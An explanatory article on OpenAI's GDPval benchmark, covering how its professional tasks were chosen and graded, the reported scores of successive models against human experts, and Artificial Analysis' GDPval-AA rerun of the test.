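# GDPval: OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work tasks

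## Why OpenAI built the test and how the tasks were made

GDPval tests how well AI models do professional work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on September 25, 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks modeled on work they had done in their own jobs. Each task ends in a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A professional and an AI model each produce a version, and other professionals from the same occupation compare the two unlabeled versions. GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because OpenAI picked occupations from the industries that contribute most to U.S. GDP.

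The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, as the "gold subset" and kept most of the rest private.

### Why test capability at all

Researchers who study AI's effect on the economy mostly measure what has already happened, such as how many people and firms have adopted it, what they use it for, and how much growth it has added. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the test, calls these measures lagging indicators. It points to electricity, airplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread from invention to general use because regulations, habits and procedures had to change. Adoption figures alone would have shown the importance of these technologies late.

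OpenAI's alternative is to measure directly what models can do. If a model can already write a price quotation that a sales manager would prefer to a colleague's, a test can detect that before any firm has reorganized its sales department. OpenAI therefore hopes that a capability score might show economic relevance early.

But the score can serve as a warning only if effects on work follow capability fairly regularly, and a delay of anywhere from years to decades is not very regular. In their ethics statement, the authors separate capability from adoption, warn that others could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and say that nobody should base hiring or firing on the results. OpenAI's economists have since given mixed accounts of this link. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) concedes that knowing which jobs AI can perform is not enough to predict what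 happens to workers, while *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) associates larger GDPval gains with faster growth in business use of the strongest models.

GDPval also continues a line of tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), starts the line with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. Later tests moved closer to jobs by having models fix software bugs, train machine-learning models and reproduce the reasoning of research papers. SWE-Lancer went furthest, using freelance programming projects and the sums clients had paid for them, but it covered only software work. With GDPval, OpenAI tried to cover many occupations, so it had to choose which ones to include.

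### Nine sectors, 44 occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, it ranked occupations by total wages and kept the top five that met its definition of "predominantly digital". OpenAI wanted to cover more but says its data budget was too small.

Total wages are the number of workers in an occupation times their mean annual salary, so a large occupation with modest pay can outrank a small, highly paid one. Where only an hourly wage was available, the authors multiplied it by 2,080 hours to get an annual salary. Many occupations exist in several sectors, and the authors assigned each to the sector that employs the most of its members. Some of the resulting placements are odd, with both private detectives and general and operations managers, who work everywhere, listed under retail trade.

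GDPval covers 44 occupations, with five in each of eight sectors and four in retail trade. The paper gives no reason for the smaller number in retail. The wages it lists for these occupations add up to about $2.99 trillion a year, which it reports as "$3T".

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total wages of the chosen occupations | Largest of them by wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | Property and community association managers |
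| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | Compliance officers |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | Supervisors of production workers |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | Software developers |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | Registered nurses |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | Financial managers |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | General and operations managers |
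| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives (non-technical) |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | Producers and directors |

A few occupations earn much of the total wages. General and operations managers ($477 billion), registered nurses ($323 billion) and software developers ($239 billion) together earn more than a third. Concierges earn the least, at $1.8 billion. They are in the test because real estate had five places to fill, while a health care occupation with $30 billion in wages would have been left out. Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so a plain average over all tasks counts concierges as much as general managers, whose combined pay is about 265 times as high. The dollar figure describes the occupations OpenAI sampled from, but GDPval scores do not weight tasks by wages.

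### What counts as digital work

To decide whether an occupation was predominantly digital, OpenAI used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, classified each task as digital or non-digital. OpenAI then calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that were digital, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more in the job.

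The weights come from O*NET's survey ratings of each task's frequency, importance and relevance. The authors scaled each rating by its maximum, averaged the three, and divided the result by the sum for all tasks in the occupation, so that the weights add up to 1. With *w* for a task's weight and *d* for GPT-4o's verdict (1 if digital, 0 if not), the occupation's digital score is

score = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

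and it needs at least 0.60 to qualify. OpenAI describes the 60% line as a starting point for the first version.

Patwardhan and colleagues work through the example of counter and rental clerks, who hire out tools, cars or party tents and take in dry cleaning. O*NET lists sixteen tasks for them, each with a weight of between about 5% and 7%. GPT-4o marked ten as digital, including computing charges (6.97%), preparing rental forms (6.23%) and keeping records of transactions (6.20%), but also explaining rental fees (6.53%) and advising customers on the care of merchandise (6.52%). It marked the other six as non-digital, such as inspecting and adjusting rental items (6.38%) and preparing merchandise for display (5.65%). The ten digital weights add up to 63.86%, which is high enough for the occupation to be included.

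The clerks passed narrowly. The smallest weight among the ten digital tasks is 5.67%, so classifying any one of them as non-digital would have dropped the clerks below 60%. Some of the classifications could easily have gone the other way. GPT-4o counted advising customers about merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what merchandise they want as non-digital.

Much of this comes from the wording of the classifier's prompt, which offered only two choices, "primarily manual/physical" and "primarily digital/knowledge work". Talking to a customer at a counter fits neither well, but GPT-4o had to choose and usually classed it as knowledge work. Six of the clerks' ten digital tasks consist mainly of dealing with customers: taking orders, explaining fees, describing items, giving advice, answering the telephone and recommending products. These six account for about 39 of the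 clerks' 63.86 points. The paperwork alone would have given them a score of roughly 25%.

Other occupations also have high scores that make sense only on this reading. Registered nurses are rated 81% digital, nurse practitioners 93%, child and family social workers 92%, and first-line supervisors of police 76%. Few people would say that a nurse spends four fifths of a shift on digital work. "Not mainly manual" would be a more accurate name for the category. OpenAI uses similar wording in its launch announcement, where the 60% refers to tasks that do not involve physical work or manual labor.

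OpenAI checked its measure against an established framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which scores occupations on their routine and non-routine cognitive and manual work. Occupations with a higher digital share scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This supports the split between mental and manual work, but it cannot show that the tasks are done on a computer, because one of the framework's non-routine cognitive scores measures interpersonal work.

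### Who wrote the tasks, and who checked them

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn postings and direct approaches, and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility, and at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, though the average was 14. They also went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts' former employers include Goldman Sachs, CVS Pharmacy and the US Department of Defense. Most of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. All of them worked in English and earned at least $40 an hour. Each occupation had at least five qualified experts.

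A new writer first produced a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer signed it off. After that, real submissions went through two kinds of checking. OpenAI's models screened each task for obvious faults: whether it belonged to the occupation, whether someone would do it mainly on a computer, whether files were missing, whether it looked like five minutes' work. The writers could ignore this feedback. Human reviewers then took the task through three stages:

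1. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements.
2. A reviewer from the occupation judged whether it was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the context supplied.
3. A third expert went back and forth with the writer until the task met the standard.

Every task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Most reviewers were task writers who had been promoted for the quality of their own tasks. They knew the trade, but the experts who rated the tasks as highly representative (4.43 out of 5 on average in the full set) were also part of the project.

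Because of the second stage, the tasks had to spell out in advance everything an employee would normally know or find out about the firm, so that an outsider from the same occupation could finish the job using only the request and the attached files. The experts who graded the gold subset rated the instructions as well specified for 89% of its tasks and underspecified for about 8%.

### What a task contains

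Every GDPval task has a request, and about two thirds also have one or more reference files. The median task in the gold subset has one file, but some tasks in the full set have as many as 38. The files include spreadsheets, slide decks, photos, audio, video and engineering drawings. Each task also includes a deliverable made by the task's writer, which is the human work that the AI models' output is compared with.

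One example OpenAI published with the launch comes from a manufacturing engineer. The factory in the scenario builds trucks that spool cable for underground mines. In each truck's final test, workers reel a big spool of cable onto the truck and back off again, twice. One person positions the spool and keeps turning it while the cable runs, and another connects the free end to the test unit and starts the reeling. The work is awkward and somewhat dangerous, and it clutters the floor. The engineer's manager wants a jig, a fixture to simplify the reeling, so that one person can run the test alone.

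An attached document gives the size of the cable drum, the information needed for the design and the required structure of the deliverable. The engineer has to design the jig in 3D modeling software, build a PowerPoint presentation around snapshots of the model, and hand in a PDF. The manager does not want the 3D file. The engineer only has to produce a preliminary concept, because stresses, strength and costs are left for separate tasks. The human expert's solution includes an exploded drawing of the reel design.

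Most tasks are closer to office work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) summarize one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quotation in Excel for a prospective client. The account manager has the client's request and a price list in Excel, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. Even the concierges write documents. Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster for *GDPval* (2026) shows a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii turns a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded procedure for booking members' lodgings.

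### How long the tasks take and what they are worth

The task writers estimated how long each task would take in real life, and reviewers corrected estimates that looked wrong. To put a dollar value on a task, OpenAI multiplied that time by the occupation's median hourly wage. OpenAI notes that the median wage probably understates the market rate for people as experienced as the task writers.

| | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile | Maximum |
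|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, gold subset | 0.5 | 2.38 | 5 | 9.49 | 10 | 100 |
| Hours, full set | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8.63 | 8 | 605 |
| Value, gold subset | $12.59 | $93.72 | $174.81 | $398.46 | $386.03 | $4,114.20 |
| Value, full set | $8.53 | $70.70 | $147.31 | $391.44 | $354.12 | $32,028.70 |

The mean length and value of GDPval tasks are higher than is typical because a few very large tasks raise them. Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, and half are worth under $150. The longest task takes 605 hours, or fifteen working weeks, and accounts for about 5% of all the hours in the set.

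Patwardhan and colleagues also give two different mean completion times for tasks in the gold subset. The summary statistics list 9.49 hours and a mean cost of $398, while the analysis of speed and cost uses 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) and $361. The often-repeated "average of 7 hours" in the paper's introduction fits the lower figure. The paper gives no explanation for the difference, and any estimate of the time AI could save depends on which mean it uses.

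### How much of each job the tasks cover

OpenAI mapped the gold subset back onto O*NET to measure how much of the work in the 44 occupations it covers. Coverage is much higher for broad categories than for specific tasks. The gold subset includes 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, such as analyzing data or thinking creatively, which is 63.4%. It also includes 25 of 35 skills, but it covers 208 of the 1,470 specific occupational tasks in the comparison, or 14.15%. The abstract's claim to cover "the majority" of work activities refers to the broad categories. The gold subset's 220 tasks could hardly cover every specific duty of 44 occupations, and the full set, which is six times as large, presumably covers more.

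Some kinds of work are missing by design. Patwardhan and colleagues left out:

- manual and physical labor;
- work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up on the job and seldom write down;
- work that requires access to personally identifiable information;
- work in proprietary software;
- communication between individuals.

OpenAI also told task writers to leave out confidential material, replaced any that remained with fictional data, and excluded dangerous or clearly harmful tasks. Every task is one-shot, meaning the model gets a single request with the full context and answers once, without asking questions or writing a second draft. OpenAI notes that a lawyer, for example, may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. The company plans to include more interactive tasks in later versions.

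A GDPval task can include the record of a conversation as a file, but not live communication, such as a rental clerk's exchange with a customer. This exclusion is somewhat inconsistent with the rule OpenAI used to select occupations. Rental clerks qualified as digital workers largely because GPT-4o counted explaining, advising and answering the telephone as knowledge work.

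## September 2025: how the work was graded and what the first results showed

A price quotation or a nursing care plan has no answer key, so OpenAI had people compare finished work. The first scores therefore depend on who the graders were, how much they agreed, and what they disliked in the work they rejected.

### How the graders compared the work

Graders read the request and the reference files, then ranked the unlabeled deliverables, one made by a human and the others by AI models. They rated each AI deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the human one, and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

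For the headline results, each of seven models attempted the 220 tasks in the gold subset three times, and three graders judged every attempt. This gave each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. Each occupation had only five tasks, so the scores by occupation are much less certain than the overall score. The human experts may also have had an advantage, since each model's work was compared with that of the person who wrote the task.

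The graders could sometimes tell which work came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The paper does not estimate how often graders guessed correctly or whether guessing made them grade more harshly or more leniently.

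### How far the graders agreed

To measure agreement, the authors turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Agreement between two graders counts as 1 when they pick the same side, 0 when they pick opposite sides, and 0.5 when one picks a side and the other calls a tie. Agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%.

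OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric written by experts. Its verdicts agreed with those of human graders 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than humans agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own output. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts, and it excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading because the grader had no internet access, could run code only in Python, or struggled with sound.

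The five-point gap may make the automated grader look better than it is, because the formula doesn't correct for agreement by chance. A rule that always picked the human deliverable, without opening either file, would agree with human graders at least 87% of the time on GPT-4o's work, since GPT-4o won or tied only about 12.5% of its comparisons. Across the four OpenAI models in the test, the rule's average agreement would be at least 71%, which matches the figure for human graders, even though the rule would be useless for ranking models. Standard statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance, but OpenAI's researchers considered them less suitable for scores that include ties.

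Random disagreement between human graders matters less for the headline scores, because much of it cancels out over 1,980 comparisons, but a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for neat layout, can still skew the scores.

### The first scores

Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that summer, reached about 39%, and its GPT-4o, from spring 2024, reached about 12.5%. The other models tested were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

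Even the best model lost more than half of its comparisons. Ties added little to GPT-5's score of 38.8%, which OpenAI's later announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) splits into 35.5% clear wins and 3.3% ties. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard also reports wins separately from wins plus ties.

Some press reports at the launch gave slightly higher figures of 49% for Claude, 40.6% for GPT-5 and 13.7% for GPT-4o. The paper OpenAI released that day already had 47.6% for Claude, and no version of it explains the difference. The launch-day paper and its October 2025 revision said that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half" of the tasks, even though 47.6% is below half. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, corrected this to "just under half", the phrase OpenAI had used in its launch announcement.

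Accounts of the trend differed too. The announcement said in one place that performance had more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and in another that it had more than tripled. The scores above give a factor of about 3.1. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, a news story on the launch, quoted OpenAI as finding "super-linear" (accelerating) improvement, while the published paper calls the improvement roughly linear. A forecast would depend heavily on which description is right, but results from four OpenAI models aren't enough to tell.

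A GDPval score measures a model together with the tools around it, and those tools differed between models. OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, partly because Claude's app had just gained a feature for creating and editing files. OpenAI gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and extra software packages. Claude could not take audio or video files, and Grok did not accept MP3s.

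### Where the models did well

Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade. In some other sectors, every model had a low win rate.

The type of file mattered a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), an article on an AI news site, gives the win rates from the paper's chart:

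| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PDF | 46% | not given |
| PowerPoint | 48% | not given |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suspects that layout and visual design swayed the graders, an advantage that disappears in plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues took a similar view in the launch-day paper, calling plain text more of a measure of "pure textual intelligence". They dropped that phrase from later versions but still warned that text deliverables tend to come from different occupations and kinds of task. The text tasks may have been harder for models. There were also few of them, since PDF, Excel and "other" files make up more than 80% of deliverables. To separate the effect of format from that of content, OpenAI would have to give graders the same work in both plain and designed form, and the paper includes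 no such experiment.

### Why the models lost

The authors used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into categories. Adding up the subtypes in the ICLR version gives the following shares of all comparisons:

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Formatting errors or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
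| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failures to follow instructions include leaving out a requested file, section or chart and delivering work in the wrong format. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not produce it. Factual errors were the least common reason for all four models.

These categories explain only a minority of the losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but its three figures add up to 18%. The authors left the label blank when a grader's reason was unclear, so the table gives no reason for at least two thirds of GPT-5's losses. Graders may often have preferred the human version without being able to identify a definite error.

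The explanation for GPT-5's losses also changed between versions. According to the October paper, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems following instructions. In the later table, failures to follow instructions accounted for more of its losses than formatting did, and Claude had fewer of these failures.

A loss can mean anything from a missing detail to a dangerous mistake, so OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They rated about 26% bad and unfit for use, and a little under half acceptable but weaker than the human version. In the remaining 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human version, which is about as much disagreement as expected from the earlier agreement figures.

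If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of everything it produced was unfit for use, and nearly 2% was catastrophic. That would make its work usable about four times out of five, twice its win-or-tie rate. Even so, one catastrophic deliverable in 55 would be alarming in a pharmacy or a law firm.

### What more reasoning and a better prompt added

OpenAI tested how much it could improve the scores without changing the model. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and users can set how much effort the models spend on this. Raising the setting from low to high added up to 4.3 percentage points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5.

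OpenAI also wrote a general prompt instructing GPT-5 to check its work before submitting it. The model had to turn every document into images, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and compare the files with the instructions. It was also told not to use a special hyphen that displays badly on some computers. OpenAI let the model fetch web pages and had it produce four versions, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best.

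The new prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5 visually inspected its deliverables 97% of the time, up from 15%. Its win rate rose by five points, more than half of the gap between it and Claude. A user with a good prompt might therefore get better work than the headline score suggests, though most of the slide decks still had serious formatting errors.

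OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether this would raise its GDPval score, and it did.

### "100x faster and 100x cheaper"

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the best models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures cover only the model's running time and fees, not human oversight, repeated attempts or the work of fitting the result into a workplace. The figures also come only from OpenAI's models, because the company could not get cost data for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

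Patwardhan and colleagues put some of the missing work back. In the simpler of their two supervised scenarios, a professional gives the task to the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review time, *H* for the time a human needs and *w* for the model's win rate,

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

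Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If a professional tries GPT-5 first, reviews the output, and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 44 minutes less than doing the task without the model, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast.

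The paper gives more prominence to a scenario in which the professional asks the model for new versions before giving up and doing the task by hand. If there is no limit on the number of attempts and each has the same chance of success, the expected time is (*M* + *R*) / *w*. For GPT-5 that is about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone.

| Model | Win rate used | Speed, model alone | Speed, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts | Cost saving, one attempt | Cost saving, repeated attempts |
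|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.90x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.13x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.18x | 1.63x |

GPT-4o was the fastest model when working alone, but it was the only one that would have slowed professionals down, because its work was so rarely good enough that checking it was mostly wasted time.

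The formula implies a break-even win rate, which the paper does not state. Trying the model once saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*. With GPT-5's times, this is 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. The same threshold applies to repeated attempts, which is why they help GPT-5 and make GPT-4o's result worse. o4-mini, at 29.1%, is just above it. Under this formula, raising the win rate from 10% to 25% would still not make trying the model faster than doing the task unaided, but each further point above 28% would save more time.

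The estimated speedup depends on what counts as good enough. The paper defines *w* as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human's. But the 39.0% it uses for GPT-5 appears to include ties, since it is closer to the 38.8% OpenAI later published for wins plus ties than to the 35.5% for clear wins. With clear wins only, the speedup from one attempt falls from 1.12 to 1.08. Counting ties is reasonable, since an employer would presumably accept work as good as an expert's, and many would accept somewhat weaker work too. If professionals kept everything that the severity ratings suggest was fit for use, *w* would be about 82%, and they would work about 2.2 times as fast.

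Other assumptions make the estimate too high or too low:

- The calculation multiplies the average win rate by the average human time. Models lose more often on long tasks, where redoing the work takes longest, so this overstates the savings.
- It charges the full human time for every failure, even when the professional could fix a formatting error in minutes. This understates them.
- The authors point out that repeated attempts should go better than they assume, because people improve their prompts and review faster with practice. On the other hand, some tasks may be beyond a model however often it tries.
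- The calculation uses the shorter of the paper's two mean task times. With the longer one, 9.49 hours, the speedup for GPT-5 would be about 1.24.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always recognizes inadequate work. GDPval's graders often disagreed even though they could compare the model's work with a human's, and a professional using AI at work would usually have only the model's version. The calculation leaves out the time firms spend reviewing human work and the chance that this work is also poor, and including these would make the models look better.

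They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they say can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. One attempt with GPT-5 reduces the average cost of a task from $361 to about $307, saving $54. As a rough calculation, suppose one deliverable in 55 is catastrophic and reviewers miss a tenth of those. About one task in 550 would then end in serious harm, and an average loss of around $30,000 per case would cancel the whole saving.

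## December 2025 to late 2026: scores rise and others rerun the test

In September 2025 the best model lost slightly more than half of its comparisons with professionals. Seven months later OpenAI reported that its newest model won or tied about 85%. OpenAI then gave no official GDPval scores at two major launches, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test, which ranks models against each other.

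### The official scores

OpenAI published these scores on the launch pages of its models. The share of ties is the win-or-tie rate minus the clear wins.

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, for comparison | December 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% |
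| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 70.9% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | not given | not given |

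OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert. On GDPval's one-shot tasks this is true even without counting ties, since GPT-5.2 clearly won 49.8% of its comparisons and lost 29.1%.

Ties nevertheless account for more than half of the improvement over GPT-5. The win-or-tie rate rose by 32.1 points, of which 14.3 came from clear wins and 17.8 from ties. Ties should become more common as models get closer to the professionals' level, but new instructions to the graders could have the same effect, and OpenAI does not say whether it changed them. OpenAI also reports a "no ties" score, which rose from 37.1% to 61.0%, a gain of 24 points instead of 32. Counting each tie as half a win gives similar figures.

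OpenAI says "expert human judges" graded GPT-5.2's work, but does not say how many there were or whether the tasks came from the gold subset or the full set. GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, which may have contributed to the higher score.

GPT-5.2 was much slower than GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that it worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals at less than 1% of their cost, while GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast. Professionals averaged 404 minutes per task, so GPT-5.2 would take about 37. If reviewing still takes 109 minutes, one supervised attempt has an expected time of 37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404, or about 263 minutes. Although GPT-5.2 was slower, its better work would let a professional work about 1.5 times as fast as without the model, up from 1.12 times with GPT-5.

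The next big gain came with GPT-5.4, which scored 83.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* states that the model ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2 had. Raising the effort from low to high had added about six points to GPT-5's score, so some of the 12-point gain over GPT-5.2 may come from the setting. OpenAI's text does not separate wins from ties. A caption in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding reasoning and computer use* gives 70.8% wins from OpenAI's chart, which would leave 12.2% for ties. But the caption puts ties at 69.2%, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%, so the split is doubtful.

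GPT-5.5 added only 1.9 points on GDPval in April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists larger gains on other tests, including 11.7 points on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 8.3 points on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. OpenAI did not say who graded the work or which tasks it used for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

The Pro versions, which take longer over each answer, also lost their advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro had beaten the standard model by 3.2 points, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.0 and 2.6 points below their standard versions. These last two differences could be due to chance and are too small to establish which model is better. If OpenAI again used 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, a score of 83% would have a standard error of 0.8 to 2.5 points, depending on how similar the verdicts on each task are.

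### How much room is left at the top

Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI could replace the human baseline with a stronger model's work. The test could then keep distinguishing good models from better ones. But a score of 50% would mean parity with another model, and the test would lose the comparison with professionals that made it interesting.

Brand and Burnham pointed out in February 2026 that some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human work, so nobody knows how high the rate of clear wins can go. For example, if a sales manager's price quotation already has the right products, prices and standards, an equally correct one from a model may only tie. Brand and Burnham therefore prefer the win-or-tie rate. GDPval's top score was 74%, compared with 4% and 30% on the other two work benchmarks they reviewed, so they considered it the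 closest of the three to saturation.

Graders' disagreements may limit the win-or-tie rate as well. Suppose a model's work really were better on every task, each grader noticed this with the same probability *p*, and nobody called a tie. The chance that two graders agree would be

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Setting this equal to the 70.8% that OpenAI measured in 2025 gives a *p* of about 82%, so a model whose work was better every time would score only about 82%. The true limit is probably higher, because large differences in quality are easier to see and ties count for the model. Still, when a model scores 85%, many of its remaining losses could reflect the graders' tastes and mistakes more than faults in the work.

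On its launch pages from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has not announced a new baseline or mentioned the more interactive version of the test that it promised in 2025. It still described GPT-5.4's score as a comparison with industry professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues presented the same 1,320 tasks and expert comparisons at ICLR 2026.

OpenAI's July 9 launch page, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives a score on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval instead of an official GDPval score. Its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives neither, and OpenAI gives no reason. The September page does include other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, in which models carry out workflows across business applications, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, so both leave more room for improvement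 than GDPval. The page also gives the model's score on a broad Artificial Analysis index that included the firm's GDPval results at the time, so the GDPval tasks still counted indirectly.

### How GDPval-AA works

Artificial Analysis introduced its version, GDPval-AA, in January 2026. Unlike OpenAI's test, it runs every model in the same way and needs no human graders:

1. Each model attempts the 220 published tasks once.
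2. All models use the same scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps. This one is called Stirrup and, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes, gives them a command line and web browsing.
3. An AI judge compares two models' unlabeled deliverables for the same task and calls a win, a loss or a tie.
4. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use.

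Using the same scaffold for every model removes one source of unfairness, although a model might do better with tools its maker designed for it. The AI judge makes it affordable to test new models as they appear, but its verdicts may differ from those of human experts, as those of OpenAI's automated grader did. The original judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but other companies' models took the top two places. GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1,399, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

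### What an Elo rating means

The difference between two models' Elo ratings predicts how they will do against each other. With *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the ratings, and a tie counting as half a win,

expected share for model 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁) / 400))

If model 1 has 1,600 points and model 2 has 1,500, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so model 1 should win 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the comparisons.

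Adding 300 points to every rating would change none of these predictions, so a ranking of models cannot by itself show how they compare with people. Model 1 would win about 15% of its comparisons with professionals if they belonged at 1,900 on the same scale, and about 85% if they belonged at 1,300. The results between the two models fit both possibilities equally well. Deciding between them requires comparisons with human work, and Brand and Burnham noted that the first GDPval-AA included no human work.

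heise online's *GPT-5.4* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 144 Elo points higher than GPT-5.2, which means it would be expected to win 70% of comparisons with that model. This figure is easy to confuse with GPT-5.2's official score of 71%, which was against professionals. GPT-5.4's 83% was also against professionals, so heise online could not say whether it or Claude Opus 4.6 was better.

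### A human reference point, for a while

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released GDPval-AA v2, which set human performance at 1,000 points. It replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of leading AI models and raised the limit for tested models from 100 to 250 turns per task. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,818 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 1,638 and GPT-5.5 with 1,531.

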